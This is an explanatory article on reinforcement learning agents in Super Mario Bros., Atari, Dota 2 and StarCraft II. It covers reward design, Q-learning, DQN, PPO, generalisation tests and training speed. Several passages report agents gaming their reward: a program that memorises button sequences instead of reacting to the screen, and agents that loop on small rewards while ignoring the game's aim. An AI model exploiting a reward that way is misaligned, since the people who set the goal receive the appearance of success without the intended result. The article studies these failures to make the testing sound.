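# Reinforcement learning in video games such as Super Mario Bros.: how far trained agents carry over beyond their training goal

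## How a game-playing agent is trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher numbers over time. Video games have been a popular way to test the method since the early 2010s because they are inexpensive to run, keep score automatically and can be restarted as often as needed. Programs trained this way have matched and then far exceeded human scores in many games, but mostly when playing the same game, on the same levels and for the same goal as in training. Whether the skill carries over to a different game, level or goal depends on what the program learned in training.

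A simple example is *Super Mario Bros.*, Nintendo's 1985 platform game, in which the player runs and jumps from left to right through a level, past pits, pipes and enemies, to a flagpole at the end. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) built a simplified version of the game's first level, World 1-1, in Python as a grid of 212 by 14 tiles and trained four kinds of program on it. In their version, Mario moves by whole tiles, cannot walk left, and follows the same six-step arc on every jump. The program receives tile coordinates instead of a picture of the screen. These simplifications limit what can be concluded from the win rates, but they make the training small enough to work through by hand.

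### One attempt at World 1-1

In reinforcement learning, the program that makes the decisions is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, the agent sends the environment only an action, and the environment sends back only a new situation and a reward, which is a single number.

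In the simplest version of the Mario level, the agent observes Mario's column, his row and how far he is through a jump. It picks one of three actions (stand still, move right, jump), the game advances by one step, and the agent receives the next observation and a reward. Mario moves at most one tile horizontally per step. A real console game draws about 60 frames (images) a second. Researchers usually let the agent choose a button press only once every few frames, often every four, and repeat that press in between.

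The agent receives a reward of +0.5 for each step to the right, −0.1 for standing still, −50 for dying in a pit or on an enemy, and +100 for reaching the flagpole. An episode is one attempt at the level, from the start until Mario reaches the flag or dies. The level then resets for the next attempt.

The agent learns to maximise the sum of its rewards over the episode, known as the return. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that the return from the start is

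G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

A winning run takes about 190 steps to the right. Without discounting, its return is 190 × 0.5 + 100 = 195, which fits the averages of 192 and 194 that two of Ponnock and Ho's agents reached on the version without blocks or enemies. For training, they set the discount factor γ to 0.99. The 190 steps then contribute about 43 instead of 95, the flag about 15 instead of 100, and the return falls to about 58. At the start of the level, most of the available return therefore comes from walking. The flag outweighs the remaining walk only when the agent is within about 110 steps of it. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and makes an early reward worth more than a late one. With γ at 0, the agent would consider only its next reward.

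A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, and it gives each action a probability based on the current observation. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a situation if it keeps following a given policy. Suppose Mario stands at the edge of a pit, 100 steps short of the flag. The value of this situation is about 69 under a policy that clears the pit and runs on without mishap, but about −50 under one that walks into the pit on the next step. The estimate applies only to one policy and one set of rewards, so changing the rewards makes it out of date even if the level looks the same.

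The rewards are also the agent's only information about its goal. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto warn designers to reward the outcome they want and not the steps towards it, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. Ponnock and Ho still reward some steps. They chose the +0.5 for forward movement so that it would matter about as much as the flag without replacing it. In the fuller versions of the level, they added +1 for breaking a brick, +3 for hitting a question block and +5 for stomping on an enemy.

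### From attempts to a policy

At the start every estimate is zero and the agent acts at random. The best-known way to improve from there is Q-learning, for which the usual reference is Watkins and Dayan's *Q-learning* (1992). The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of situation and action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best action at every step after that. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

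Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, and max takes the highest entry for s′ over all actions a′. The learning rate α, 0.1 in the Mario study, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the entry for "move right" on some tile is 20. Mario moves right and receives a reward of 0.5, and the best entry on the new tile is 30. The value calculated from this step is 0.5 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.2, which is 10.2 above the old estimate. The agent adds a tenth of the difference, so the entry becomes 21.02.

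These corrections spread information about the flag backwards, one tile at a time. The first win raises the entry for the last step from 0 to about 10. The entry for the step before it rises only when Mario next passes that way, and the entry before that rises later still. On the simplest version of the level, the Q-learning agent needed about 2,100 episodes on average to reach an 80% win rate.

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never learn about the others, so Ponnock and Ho make their agents act at random with some probability. This probability starts at 1, is multiplied by 0.999 with each episode, and stops falling at 0.01 for the agents that use tables.

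Two more of their agents use the same kind of table but update it differently. SARSA replaces the highest next entry in the formula with the entry for the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. This tends to keep the agent on safer paths during training. The Monte Carlo agent waits until the episode ends, then moves each entry it used towards the average of the returns that have followed it so far. All of these methods are model-free, meaning the agent acts on stored estimates without simulating the level ahead.

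### DQN and PPO

A table works as long as there are few situations. The simplest Mario version has at most 20,776 situations (212 columns × 14 rows × 7 jump phases). No table could hold an entry for every possible screen image of a video game.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, which they named the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs an estimated return for each available action. The training target is the same as in Q-learning, the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next situation. However, the algorithm now adjusts the network's weights, which all screens share, so a correction for one screen also shifts the estimates for similar screens. This can help on screens the agent has never seen, but it can also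 do harm where similar screens call for different moves.

Successive screens are nearly alike, and a network that learned from them in order could get caught in a feedback loop. While "left" looks like the best move, for example, nearly all new examples come from the left-hand side. To avoid this, Mnih and colleagues stored the most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. Because scores differ so much in scale between Atari games, they also counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training, so the agent could not distinguish a large bonus from a small one. Its training goal was therefore close to the game's score but not identical to it.

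PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, skips the detour through action values. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, train a network that puts out the probabilities of the actions directly. The agent plays for a while with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates the advantage A, meaning how much better things went than the value function had predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The risk is to overdo it, because a batch of experience is a guide only to policies close to the one that produced it. PPO therefore looks at the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of an action and maximises the average of

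min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at 0.8 and 1.2, the limits that worked best in the paper. If the old policy jumped at the edge of a pit with probability 0.20 and the jump turned out well, the formula gives no further credit once the new probability passes 0.24. The limit matters in practice. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with it and −0.39 without any limit. The negative figure came from one task, on which the unrestrained version ended up much worse than random play.

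### Results on the rebuilt level

Ponnock and Ho trained a small DQN, which received the tile data but no images. They did not train a PPO agent. Each agent had five runs of 10,000 episodes on each of three versions of the level. The first has only terrain, the second adds blocks, and the third also adds 17 enemies. The table gives the share of wins over the last 500 episodes.

| Agent | Terrain only | With blocks | With blocks and enemies |
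|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 98.8% | 98.9% | 86.5% |
| SARSA | 100.0% | 99.8% | 84.4% |
| Monte Carlo | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| DQN | 10.6% | 93.4% | 76.4% |

The tabular agents outperformed the network on every version. Ponnock and Ho's explanation is that the right move differs from column to column, and a table records it separately for each place while a network treats neighbouring places as similar. Their DQN became cautious, stomping 1.4 enemies per episode while the other agents stomped more than three. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not quite even because the win rates come from training episodes with exploration still switched on. The DQN still acted at random on one step in 20, while the other agents had come down to one in 100. Over a run of 190 steps, the DQN would take nine or ten random actions and the other agents two, and any of these can drop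 Mario into a pit.

Ponnock and Ho attribute the 10.6% to a store of experience that filled up with deaths, and they credit the recovery on the second version to the frequent small rewards from blocks. But the second version also gave the agent a view of the surrounding blocks, which added 56 numbers to its input, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

With enemies present, the Monte Carlo agent's win rate was eight percentage points higher than the Q-learning agent's, yet their average returns were nearly equal, at 173.9 and 173.3. Both agents were trained to maximize return, though a person watching would have cared whether they reached the flag.

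All of these scores come from the level the agent trained on. Ponnock and Ho also cut World 1-1 into six segments, rearranged them, and trained a new agent from scratch for each order. In the original order, the Monte Carlo agent won 94.7% of its attempts over ten runs. In reverse order it won 48.5%, and four of the ten runs ended with a win rate below 10%. These results show how well an agent can learn each version of the level, but not how an agent trained on one order would do on another.

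An agent that stores what it learns in a table will probably do badly on a new level. Every situation in the table includes Mario's column, and an entry for column 60 carries no information about column 61 or about another level with a pit at column 60. Later versions included a view of nearby tiles, which was supposed to teach the agent that a block overhead makes a jump worthwhile wherever it is. But the observation still included the column, and a table, unlike a neural network, cannot connect one entry with a similar one.

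### Four kinds of change

How well an agent copes with something new depends on what is new about it. Four cases cover most of the experiments with games:

- A new level keeps the rules, the look and the goal, and changes the layout. An example is World 1-1 with its pits and pipes in other places.
- An altered version of the same game changes how the game looks or behaves, for instance through new colours, faster enemies or a higher jump.
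- A new goal in the same game leaves the game as it was and changes what earns reward, such as coins in place of the flag.
- A new game changes nearly everything at once, often including what the buttons do.

The division follows Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with some regrouping. "Zero-shot" means that the agent faces the new situation with no further training. They sort test environments by whether the starting state (including the layout), the dynamics (how the game responds to actions), the observations or the reward varies. As the terms are used here, a new level changes the starting state, an altered version changes the observations or dynamics, and a new goal changes the reward. A new game may fall outside their scheme, which assumes that the set of actions stays fixed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*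 (2025) has a coarser division, with "task generalisation" for a changed reward and "dynamics generalisation" for changed dynamics.

Researchers have studied some of these cases more than others. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues list, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. None varies the reward alone. They attribute the imbalance largely to effort, since it is easier to rearrange or repaint a level than to build a game engine with adjustable physics. Changing the reward also requires some way to indicate the new goal to the agent. If coins now count and the flag does not, an agent that receives only the screen cannot find this out before it acts. If it runs past every coin to the flag, it lacked that information, and the test does not show whether it has the skill to collect the coins.

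### A general algorithm and a general agent

Success across many games can mean having a general algorithm or a general agent. A general algorithm is a training procedure that works on many games but trains a new network from scratch for each one. A general agent is a single trained network that can handle a change of game on its own.

DQN was a general algorithm. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design, learning rule and settings for seven Atari games, with no knowledge of any particular game built in, which was a real advance on systems with hand-made features. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post for general readers about a later version, describes DQN as working "out of the box" across a wide range of games. This is true of the training procedure but not of a trained network. The network has one output for each valid action, and the seven games in the 2013 paper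 had between 4 and 18 valid actions, so a network trained for a game with 4 actions had no outputs for most of the actions in a game with 18.

Kirk and colleagues note that the standard Atari benchmark tests a policy in exactly the environment it trained in, so a network that memorised its game could score as well as one that learned something broader. The Mario study has the same limit on a smaller scale. Its Monte Carlo procedure learned all three versions of World 1-1 and most of the rearranged ones, but it filled a new table for each.

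## Scores on the games the agents were trained on

The best-known successes of game-playing programs are high scores in games they had practised beforehand, in one case for the equivalent of four decades. These results range from a single Mario level to matches against world champions, and they differ a good deal in what each program trained on and what it then had to do.

### Learned controllers and a planner in Mario

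Mario became a common test for such programs in 2009. That year, in *Super Mario Evolution*, Togelius, Karakovskiy and colleagues used a method modelled on natural selection to train neural networks to play a clone of the game. The method lets many networks play, keeps the best, and changes them slightly to produce the next batch. The networks learned to clear individual easy levels but had trouble with levels they had not practised. *Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) cites this work as an example of agents that play individual levels well because they overfit, meaning that they adapt to the details of those levels rather than to what Mario levels have in common.

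Two of the researchers also started a public competition, which Togelius, Shaker and colleagues (2013) describe in *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012*. It used *Infinite Mario Bros*, an open-source clone by Markus Persson. Every 40 milliseconds, a competing program received a 22 by 22 grid of Mario's surroundings and returned one of 16 actions. Its score depended on how far Mario got towards the goal in 40 levels made by the game's own level generator.

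Robin Baumgarten of Imperial College London won against 14 other entries with a program that cleared every level. The program used A*, a standard search algorithm, rather than learning to play. It also used a forward model, a simulator of the game that lets a program try out moves before making them. From Mario's current position, the program simulates each possible action and estimates how much longer Mario would then need to get to the right. It extends the most promising path by another action and repeats this until its time is up. Mario makes the first moves of the best path found, and the search starts again from his new position.

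With 16 actions every 40 milliseconds, one second of play allows 16²⁵ different sequences, or about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to try. A* leaves nearly all of them unexplored because, by its estimate, they are worse than the path it is already following.

The entries that relied on learning did not come close to this. But the planner's success is weak evidence of how well learning works, because the two methods choose moves differently. A planner works out its moves for the level in front of it, so a new level is no harder for it than an old one, while a trained policy has to contain the right move already. The planner also needs a simulator that is both accurate and fast, and Arimura and colleagues point out that most games do not provide one.

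The organisers built the 2010 competition around a weakness in the planner. They added dead ends, where Mario can choose between several paths and cannot tell in advance which one leads on. A search that favours progress to the right runs into the dead end, and the number of alternatives it must check when backtracking grows too quickly. None of the nine entries cleared all the levels that year. The winner, REALM, combined the two approaches. It used rules produced by an evolutionary algorithm to choose what Mario should try to do next, and A* to work out the button presses.

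Togelius and colleagues added a separate track for programs that learn, which measured only skill on the training level. Each program played the same level 10,000 times and was then scored on its next attempt. The organisers reasoned that a good program should be able to clear any level at first sight, but that achieving the fastest run with the highest score usually requires knowing the level. Only four programs entered, and a version of REALM won again.

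Researchers and hobbyists have since trained many DQN and PPO agents on the levels of the original Nintendo game, usually with one network per level. With enough training, such an agent can reliably clear its level. But in 2026 Arimura and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether an agent without a forward model could reliably win levels it had never seen.

### Atari and the human benchmark

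Most of the research on game scores has used the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of several dozen Atari 2600 games with a common interface for agents. The version of DQN that Mnih and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015 played 49 of them. A separate network trained on each game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at normal speed (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2017). In 29 games, DQN reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score, which was the *Nature* paper's threshold for human-level play.

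A point in one Atari game is not worth the same as a point in another, so researchers convert the scores before they compare them. The usual measure is the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A human-normalised score counts random play as 0% and the human benchmark as 100%. In *Skiing*, where scores are negative because they reflect the time taken, random play scores −17,098.1 and the human benchmark is −4,336.9. An agent that scored −10,000 would be 7,098.1 points above random play. The human benchmark is 12,761.2 points above random play, so the agent's human-normalised score would be 7,098.1 / 12,761.2, or about 56%.

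*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the DeepMind agent of that name, the first to exceed 100% on all 57 games of the standard set. Like DQN, Agent57 is a general algorithm that produces a separate agent for each game rather than one general agent. The team trained on each game with six random seeds, for a total of 342 training runs.

Earlier agents had failed on two kinds of games. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and a few others, the agent may need hundreds of actions before it receives its first reward, so it has nothing to learn from. In *Skiing*, the agent receives its reward, which includes a five-second penalty for each missed gate, only at the end of the run, and it has to work out which of its many earlier moves lost time.

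Agent57 deals with both by learning 32 policies at once. Each has its own discount factor and its own weight for a bonus that the agent receives for reaching unfamiliar situations. A policy with a large bonus explores, and one without a bonus plays for the score. The researchers demonstrated the difference in a small test room where touching the only coin earns one point and ends the episode. The best policy for the score walks straight to the coin, while the best one for a large enough bonus avoids it and visits every other square.

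The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999, and the choice matters a great deal in *Skiing*. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of its value, and at 0.9999 for about 90%. Using 0.9999 for every game made training very unstable across the full set. A separate component therefore tries the 32 policies, one per episode, and increasingly chooses those that score well in the current game.

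The table compares Agent57 with R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent that it builds on, and with MuZero, also from DeepMind. All figures except the number of games are human-normalised scores. The capped mean counts every score above 100% as 100%.

| | Agent57 | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the human benchmark | 57 | 52 | 51 |
| Capped mean | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,622% | 5,662% |
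| Median | 1,933% | 1,936% | 2,382% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 50% | 0.03% |

MuZero has the highest mean and median and the lowest capped mean. In *Beam Rider* it scored 27,469%, which adds 482 percentage points to its mean over 57 games. In *Venture* it did no better than random play. A perfect run in *Skiing* would score only 108%, because the human benchmark there is close to the optimum. The mean therefore depends mostly on a few games in which scores can grow almost without limit. The number of games in which an agent beats the human benchmark is a better measure of how widely a training procedure works.

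Like Baumgarten's Mario program, MuZero looks ahead before it moves, but it does so without being given a simulator. It learns a model of the game from its own play, using about 20 billion frames per game, and searches with that model. The model covers only the game it has practised, so MuZero lacks the advantage that a ready-made simulator gave Baumgarten's program on new levels.

The benchmark is not very demanding. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues call it average human performance and acknowledge that it may underestimate what people can do. They also report, for each game, the highest average that the agent reached at any point in training. Machado and colleagues had criticised this practice three years earlier, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high and because it hides cases where an agent learns a good policy and then loses it. In *Centipede*, one of the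 agents they tested reached a high score early and later collapsed. They recommend reporting the average over the last episodes of training instead.

### How much play the scores took

Agent57 needed 5 billion frames per game to pass the human benchmark on the first 51 games. It passed the benchmark on the last game, *Skiing*, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second.

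Scores are hard to compare when agents have had different amounts of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists results for Agent57 after 1 billion and 90 billion frames, alongside those of a later agent called MEME. In *Asterix*, Agent57 scored about 2,800 points after 1 billion frames and 763,000 after 90 billion, while MEME scored 862,000 after 200 million. But in *Beam Rider*, MEME scored 52,000 after 1 billion frames, less than Agent57's 284,000 after 90 billion. Results can also vary widely between runs with the same settings. In *Bank Heist*, MEME averaged 88,000 points after 1 billion frames, with a spread of plus or minus 105,000.

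### Matches against professional players

Two later projects trained agents on games that are more complex than Atari games and that people play professionally. In *Dota 2*, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one of more than a hundred characters, called heroes. OpenAI trained its system, OpenAI Five, mostly by letting it play against itself. OpenAI Five lost its exhibition games against professional players in August 2018, but in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

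These matches used a restricted version of *Dota 2*, with 17 heroes to choose from and no items that let a player control several units at once. The system received the state of the game as numbers, such as positions and health, instead of reading the screen. Whenever an update changed the game during the project, OpenAI had to train the system further.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies as one of three races. It first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by playing against other versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games took place on one map, and both sides played the Protoss race, which TLO did not usually play. A month later MaNa won a live game against a new version, which had to move a camera around the map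 as human players do. By late 2019 DeepMind had trained a separate network for each race, and all three ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official ladder.

A human opponent does something different in every match, so neither system could have won by repeating a fixed series of moves. In this respect, the victories are better evidence of skill than a high score in most Atari games. However, the agents played with the heroes, races and rules they had practised, and they were tested on winning, which was also their training goal. The match against OG does not show how OpenAI Five would have played with the heroes it had never used.

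### Results from 2025 and 2026

After Agent57 passed the benchmark on every game in the Atari set, further records on those games became less informative. Researchers now often take agents with good training scores and test what else they can do. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) downloaded most of their Atari agents from the developers' own collections. These agents had already trained for 200 million frames, as DQN had in 2015, and the researchers tested them on altered versions of the games.

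Ponnock and Ho reported win rates on the Mario level used for training. Arimura and colleagues trained PPO agents on up to 50,000 generated Mario levels and judged them mainly on 1,000 others.

### Memorised button presses

An agent can score well by finding one good sequence of button presses and repeating it, without learning to respond to what happens on the screen. This works because the original Atari console had no source of random numbers, and in the emulator researchers use, almost every game starts in the same state and reacts to the same inputs in the same way.

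Machado and colleagues tested how far memorization can go with a program they call the Brute. It stores every sequence of moves it has tried and the points each earned. In each new episode, it replays the best sequence found so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better one. Because the game never varies, a single try shows exactly how many points a sequence earns. In an earlier comparison under different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

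To detect such programs, the researchers introduced "sticky actions". At every frame there is a 25% chance that the emulator ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the last action it executed. A new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time, and two frames late about 5% of the time. A player who watches the screen hardly notices these delays, but they break memorised sequences that depend on exact timing. If a run needs ten button changes on exactly the right frames, the chance that all ten happen on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, and with 100 changes it is practically zero.

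The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training, without and with sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

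Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. With sticky actions, the Brute lost about 90% of its score or more in both games, while DQN's scores barely changed. So DQN was not just replaying a sequence in these five games, and its scores there are evidence that it reacts to the screen. Scores without sticky actions had revealed little about this, since the Brute had outscored DQN in two of the games while ignoring the screen.

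Other ways of adding randomness are less effective than sticky actions. Many researchers, including the DQN team in 2015, let a random number of frames pass before the agent takes control. This changes the starting point, but everything after it is still predictable, and according to Machado and colleagues, programs like the Brute still do well. In *Freeway* the delay has no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones breaks up memorised sequences, but it can penalise good play. In *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single wrong jump can lose a life. With sticky actions, the agent can let go of the joystick early enough that the previous movement will probably stop before it does any harm.

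Mario research has the same problem. The organisers of the Mario competition removed every source of chance from their version of the game. The learning track allowed 10,000 attempts at one level, so a program could in principle have won with a memorised run.

Sticky actions only affect the timing of the agent's moves. The levels, colours, enemy behaviour and rewards are the same in the test as in training, and an agent may depend on any of them. In some games it can also raise its score by collecting small rewards in an endless loop, ignoring what a human player would regard as the aim. Sticky actions also don't show whether the training procedure is as general as it seems. If researchers choose its settings by testing them on the same 60 games they report, the procedure may suit those games better than others. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the settings on one group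 of games and testing on the rest.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with sticky actions, meaning a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action. The agents' scores still fell on many altered games, including easier ones. In *Pong*, for example, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, and earlier research found that agents use the paddle's position to judge where the ball is. This works equally well with or without sticky actions, but it fails once the paddle stops following the ball.

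## How much faster training becomes with more hardware

Agent57 learned *Skiing* from an amount of play that would take 41 years at normal speed, but its training took less time than that. An emulator can run an old game much faster than the original console did, and many copies of the game can run side by side. For many games, this has cut the time training takes from days to minutes. The agents still need about as much play as before, and sometimes more.

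### One round of training

In the simplest form of parallel training, the same four steps repeat:

1. Many copies of the game run at once, each at a different point, and each sends its current screen to the network.
2. The network picks an action for every copy, and all the copies advance by one step.
3. After a set number of steps, the learner (the part of the program that adjusts the network's weights) collects the experience from all the copies and updates the network.
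4. The copies carry on with the new version of the network.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) train PPO agents this way on rebuilt Atari games. In their basic setup, eight copies play 128 steps each, for 1,024 steps of experience in total. The learner splits these into four batches of 256, works through all of them four times and then discards them. For their fastest runs from screen images, they use 2,048 copies. If each copy still plays 128 steps, one round yields 262,144 steps.

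Running hundreds of copies of the game also makes the experience more varied, because the copies are at different points. The learner can therefore use the screens immediately, without the experience replay that DQN needed.

### The slowest part sets the pace

Atari emulators normally run on a computer's main processor, the CPU. Neural networks usually run on a graphics processor, or GPU, which does thousands of simple calculations at once. Suarez (2025) says in *PufferLib 2.0* that an Atari game runs at a few thousand steps a second on one CPU core. He develops PufferLib, a free library for fast training, and estimates that older libraries keep a modern GPU busy only 5 to 20% of the time. A better GPU would hardly speed up training with those libraries.

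Copying data also slows training. If every game runs as a separate program with its own memory, the computer has to copy each screen before the network can read it. PufferLib avoids most of this copying because its games write their observations directly into memory that the network also uses. Waiting for the slowest game in each step causes another delay. EnvPool, a system from 2022, reduces this wait by running more games than the network handles at a time and passing on whichever finish first. Many systems also use double buffering, in which half the games advance while the network chooses actions for the other half.

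Once the games run fast enough, the learner limits the speed of training. Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PlayTrain* with simplified clones of eight Atari games. The clones ran 20.8 times as fast as the originals without a learner, but only 5.8 times as fast with one attached.

A standard formula describes this effect for a system whose parts take turns. If the games take up a share p of the training time and become k times faster, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

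1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

With the games making up 87% of the work (p) and running 20.8 times faster (k), training becomes 5.8 times faster. Even if the games ran infinitely fast, training would be only about 7.7 times faster (1/0.13), because the other 13% of the work would take as long as before.

### Experience from an older policy

When training runs in rounds, the games pause while the learner updates the network. *IMPALA* (Espeholt et al., 2018), a DeepMind system, removed this pause. Separate programs called actors play continuously and put their experience in a queue for the learner. Each actor fetches the latest version of the network before it starts a new stretch of play.

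The learner may update the network several times before it reaches an item in the queue, so the experience comes from a slightly outdated policy. IMPALA corrects for this with V-trace, which compares how likely an action is under the current policy with how likely it was when the actor chose it.

Suppose the old policy jumped at the edge of a pit with probability 0.5, and the learner has since lowered this to 0.1. Jumps are then five times as common in the queue as they would be under the current policy. V-trace divides the new probability by the old one and multiplies the normal weight of the jump's outcome by this ratio, 0.2. If the probability had risen from 0.2 to 0.6 instead, the ratio would be 3, but V-trace caps it, usually at 1. Without the cap, ten steps in a row with a ratio of 3 would give one stretch of play about 59,000 times the normal weight, because the ratios multiply over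 successive steps.

V-trace can correct for only a modest delay. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* describes an attempt to use it to keep valuable experience from one round to the next, which failed because the experience was too far from the current policy.

### *Breakout* in 21 minutes

Adamski, Adamski and colleagues (2018) give enough detail in *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* to work out how much extra hardware speeds up training. They trained agents to play *Breakout*, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, on 64 machines with 12 CPU cores each. Every machine ran ten copies of the game. They used a version of A3C, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, as PPO does.

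At first, each machine updated the shared network as soon as it finished its calculations. By then, other machines had usually changed the network, so the update was based on an outdated version. In one run, the score rose for about 50 minutes and then suddenly fell to zero. The researchers suspected that the outdated updates had caused the drop, and switched to a design that waits for all machines to finish before each update.

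Waiting solved this problem, but training could then go only as fast as the slowest machine. All the machines also exchanged data at the same time, about 263 megabytes per update. The researchers cut the network's weights by 39% to reduce this traffic, and the network learned as quickly as before.

The agents reached an average of 300 points, far above a human tester's score, after 21 minutes on a cluster with 768 cores. The researchers compare this with ten hours on a single 24-core machine. Training was therefore about 29 times faster on 32 times as many cores. The cluster used slightly more computing time in total, about 269 core-hours compared with 240 for the single machine.

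The comparison looks less favourable against the team's other baseline, their own program on one 12-core machine, which took 14.2 hours, or 170 core-hours. The cluster was 41 times faster but had 64 times as many cores, so it used 58% more core-hours. Adamski and colleagues describe the speed-up as linear for up to 64 machines, but note that communication had begun to slow the system at that size.

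*Breakout* suited the method, but *Pong* took four hours on the same cluster. In *Space Invaders*, an agent trained on the cluster scored 650 points after half an hour, while DeepMind's original A3C scored 1,400 after 15 hours. The researchers caution that scores from different programs are hard to compare, but a short training time means little unless the agent's score is also known.

### From clusters to a single GPU

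The first DQN agents needed about eight days on a GPU to outplay a casual human player. In 2015, DeepMind's Gorila system spread DQN's training over as many as 130 machines and made it roughly ten times faster. A3C, from 2016, needed only hours on a single 16-core CPU. In 2018, Adam Stooke and Pieter Abbeel trained some Atari agents in under ten minutes on one computer with eight GPUs. IMPALA, from the same year, processed 250,000 frames a second, over 30 times as many as single-machine A3C.

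In all of these systems, the games still ran on CPUs. CuLE, released by Nvidia researchers in 2020, moved the Atari emulator to the GPU, but it depends on now-obsolete software, and Delfosse and colleagues could not get it to work in 2026. EnvPool kept the games on the CPU but ran them in parallel within one program. In tests by Delfosse and colleagues, it reached at most 280,000 steps a second on a machine with 128 cores, with no agent being trained.

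The fastest current systems don't use an emulator. JAXtari reimplements 45 Atari games so that the game and the network both run on the GPU, which avoids copying screens between processors. On one A100 data-centre GPU, PPO completed 100 million steps in 32 minutes on average across 15 games. At four frames per step, this is 77 days of play at the original speed, so training ran about 3,500 times faster than real time.

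The average fell to 8 minutes when object data (the positions and other properties of things on the screen) replaced images. The GPU then doesn't have to draw images, and about four times as many copies of the game fit into its memory.

Without training, the JAXtari games run at a million steps a second or more. The 32-minute average works out at only about 52,000 steps a second, so the network probably takes up most of the training time, both in choosing actions and in learning from them.

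PlayTrain uses a large language model to write games in JavaScript from short descriptions. Truong and colleagues trained agents on 24 such games, all clones of existing ones, at an average of 1.07 million steps a second. They used IMPALA with a small network on one machine with four H100 GPUs and 92 CPU cores. With a larger network, the speed fell to 0.35 million steps a second and hardly varied between games, because the learner had become the bottleneck.

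Most of the roughly 20-fold difference between the PlayTrain and JAXtari figures comes from the setup. A PlayTrain step covers one frame instead of four, and the machine has four GPUs. With PPO and the same small network, PlayTrain reached 185,000 steps a second, or about 46,000 per GPU, which is close to JAXtari's rate. The PPO runs did not use double buffering, so the choice of algorithm explains only part of the drop from PlayTrain's higher figure.

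The shortest reported times are the PufferLib developer's own claims. Suarez reports that PufferLib 3.0 solves its own version of *Pong* in 3 to 5 seconds and its own *Breakout* in 20 to 30 seconds on one RTX 5090, a gaming GPU. In the documentation for version 5.0, PufferAI promises a *Breakout* policy in under a second, but only as an installation test and without giving a score.

| System | Games | Hardware | Reported speed |
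|---|---|---|---|
| JAXtari, from images | 15 rebuilt Atari games | one A100 | 100 million steps in 32 minutes |
| JAXtari, from object data | 15 rebuilt Atari games | one A100 | 100 million steps in 8 minutes |
| PlayTrain, small network | 24 clones | four H100s, 92 CPU cores | 1.07 million steps a second |
| PlayTrain, larger network | 24 clones | four H100s, 92 CPU cores | 0.35 million steps a second |
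| PufferLib 3.0 | own *Pong* | one RTX 5090 | solved in 3 to 5 seconds |

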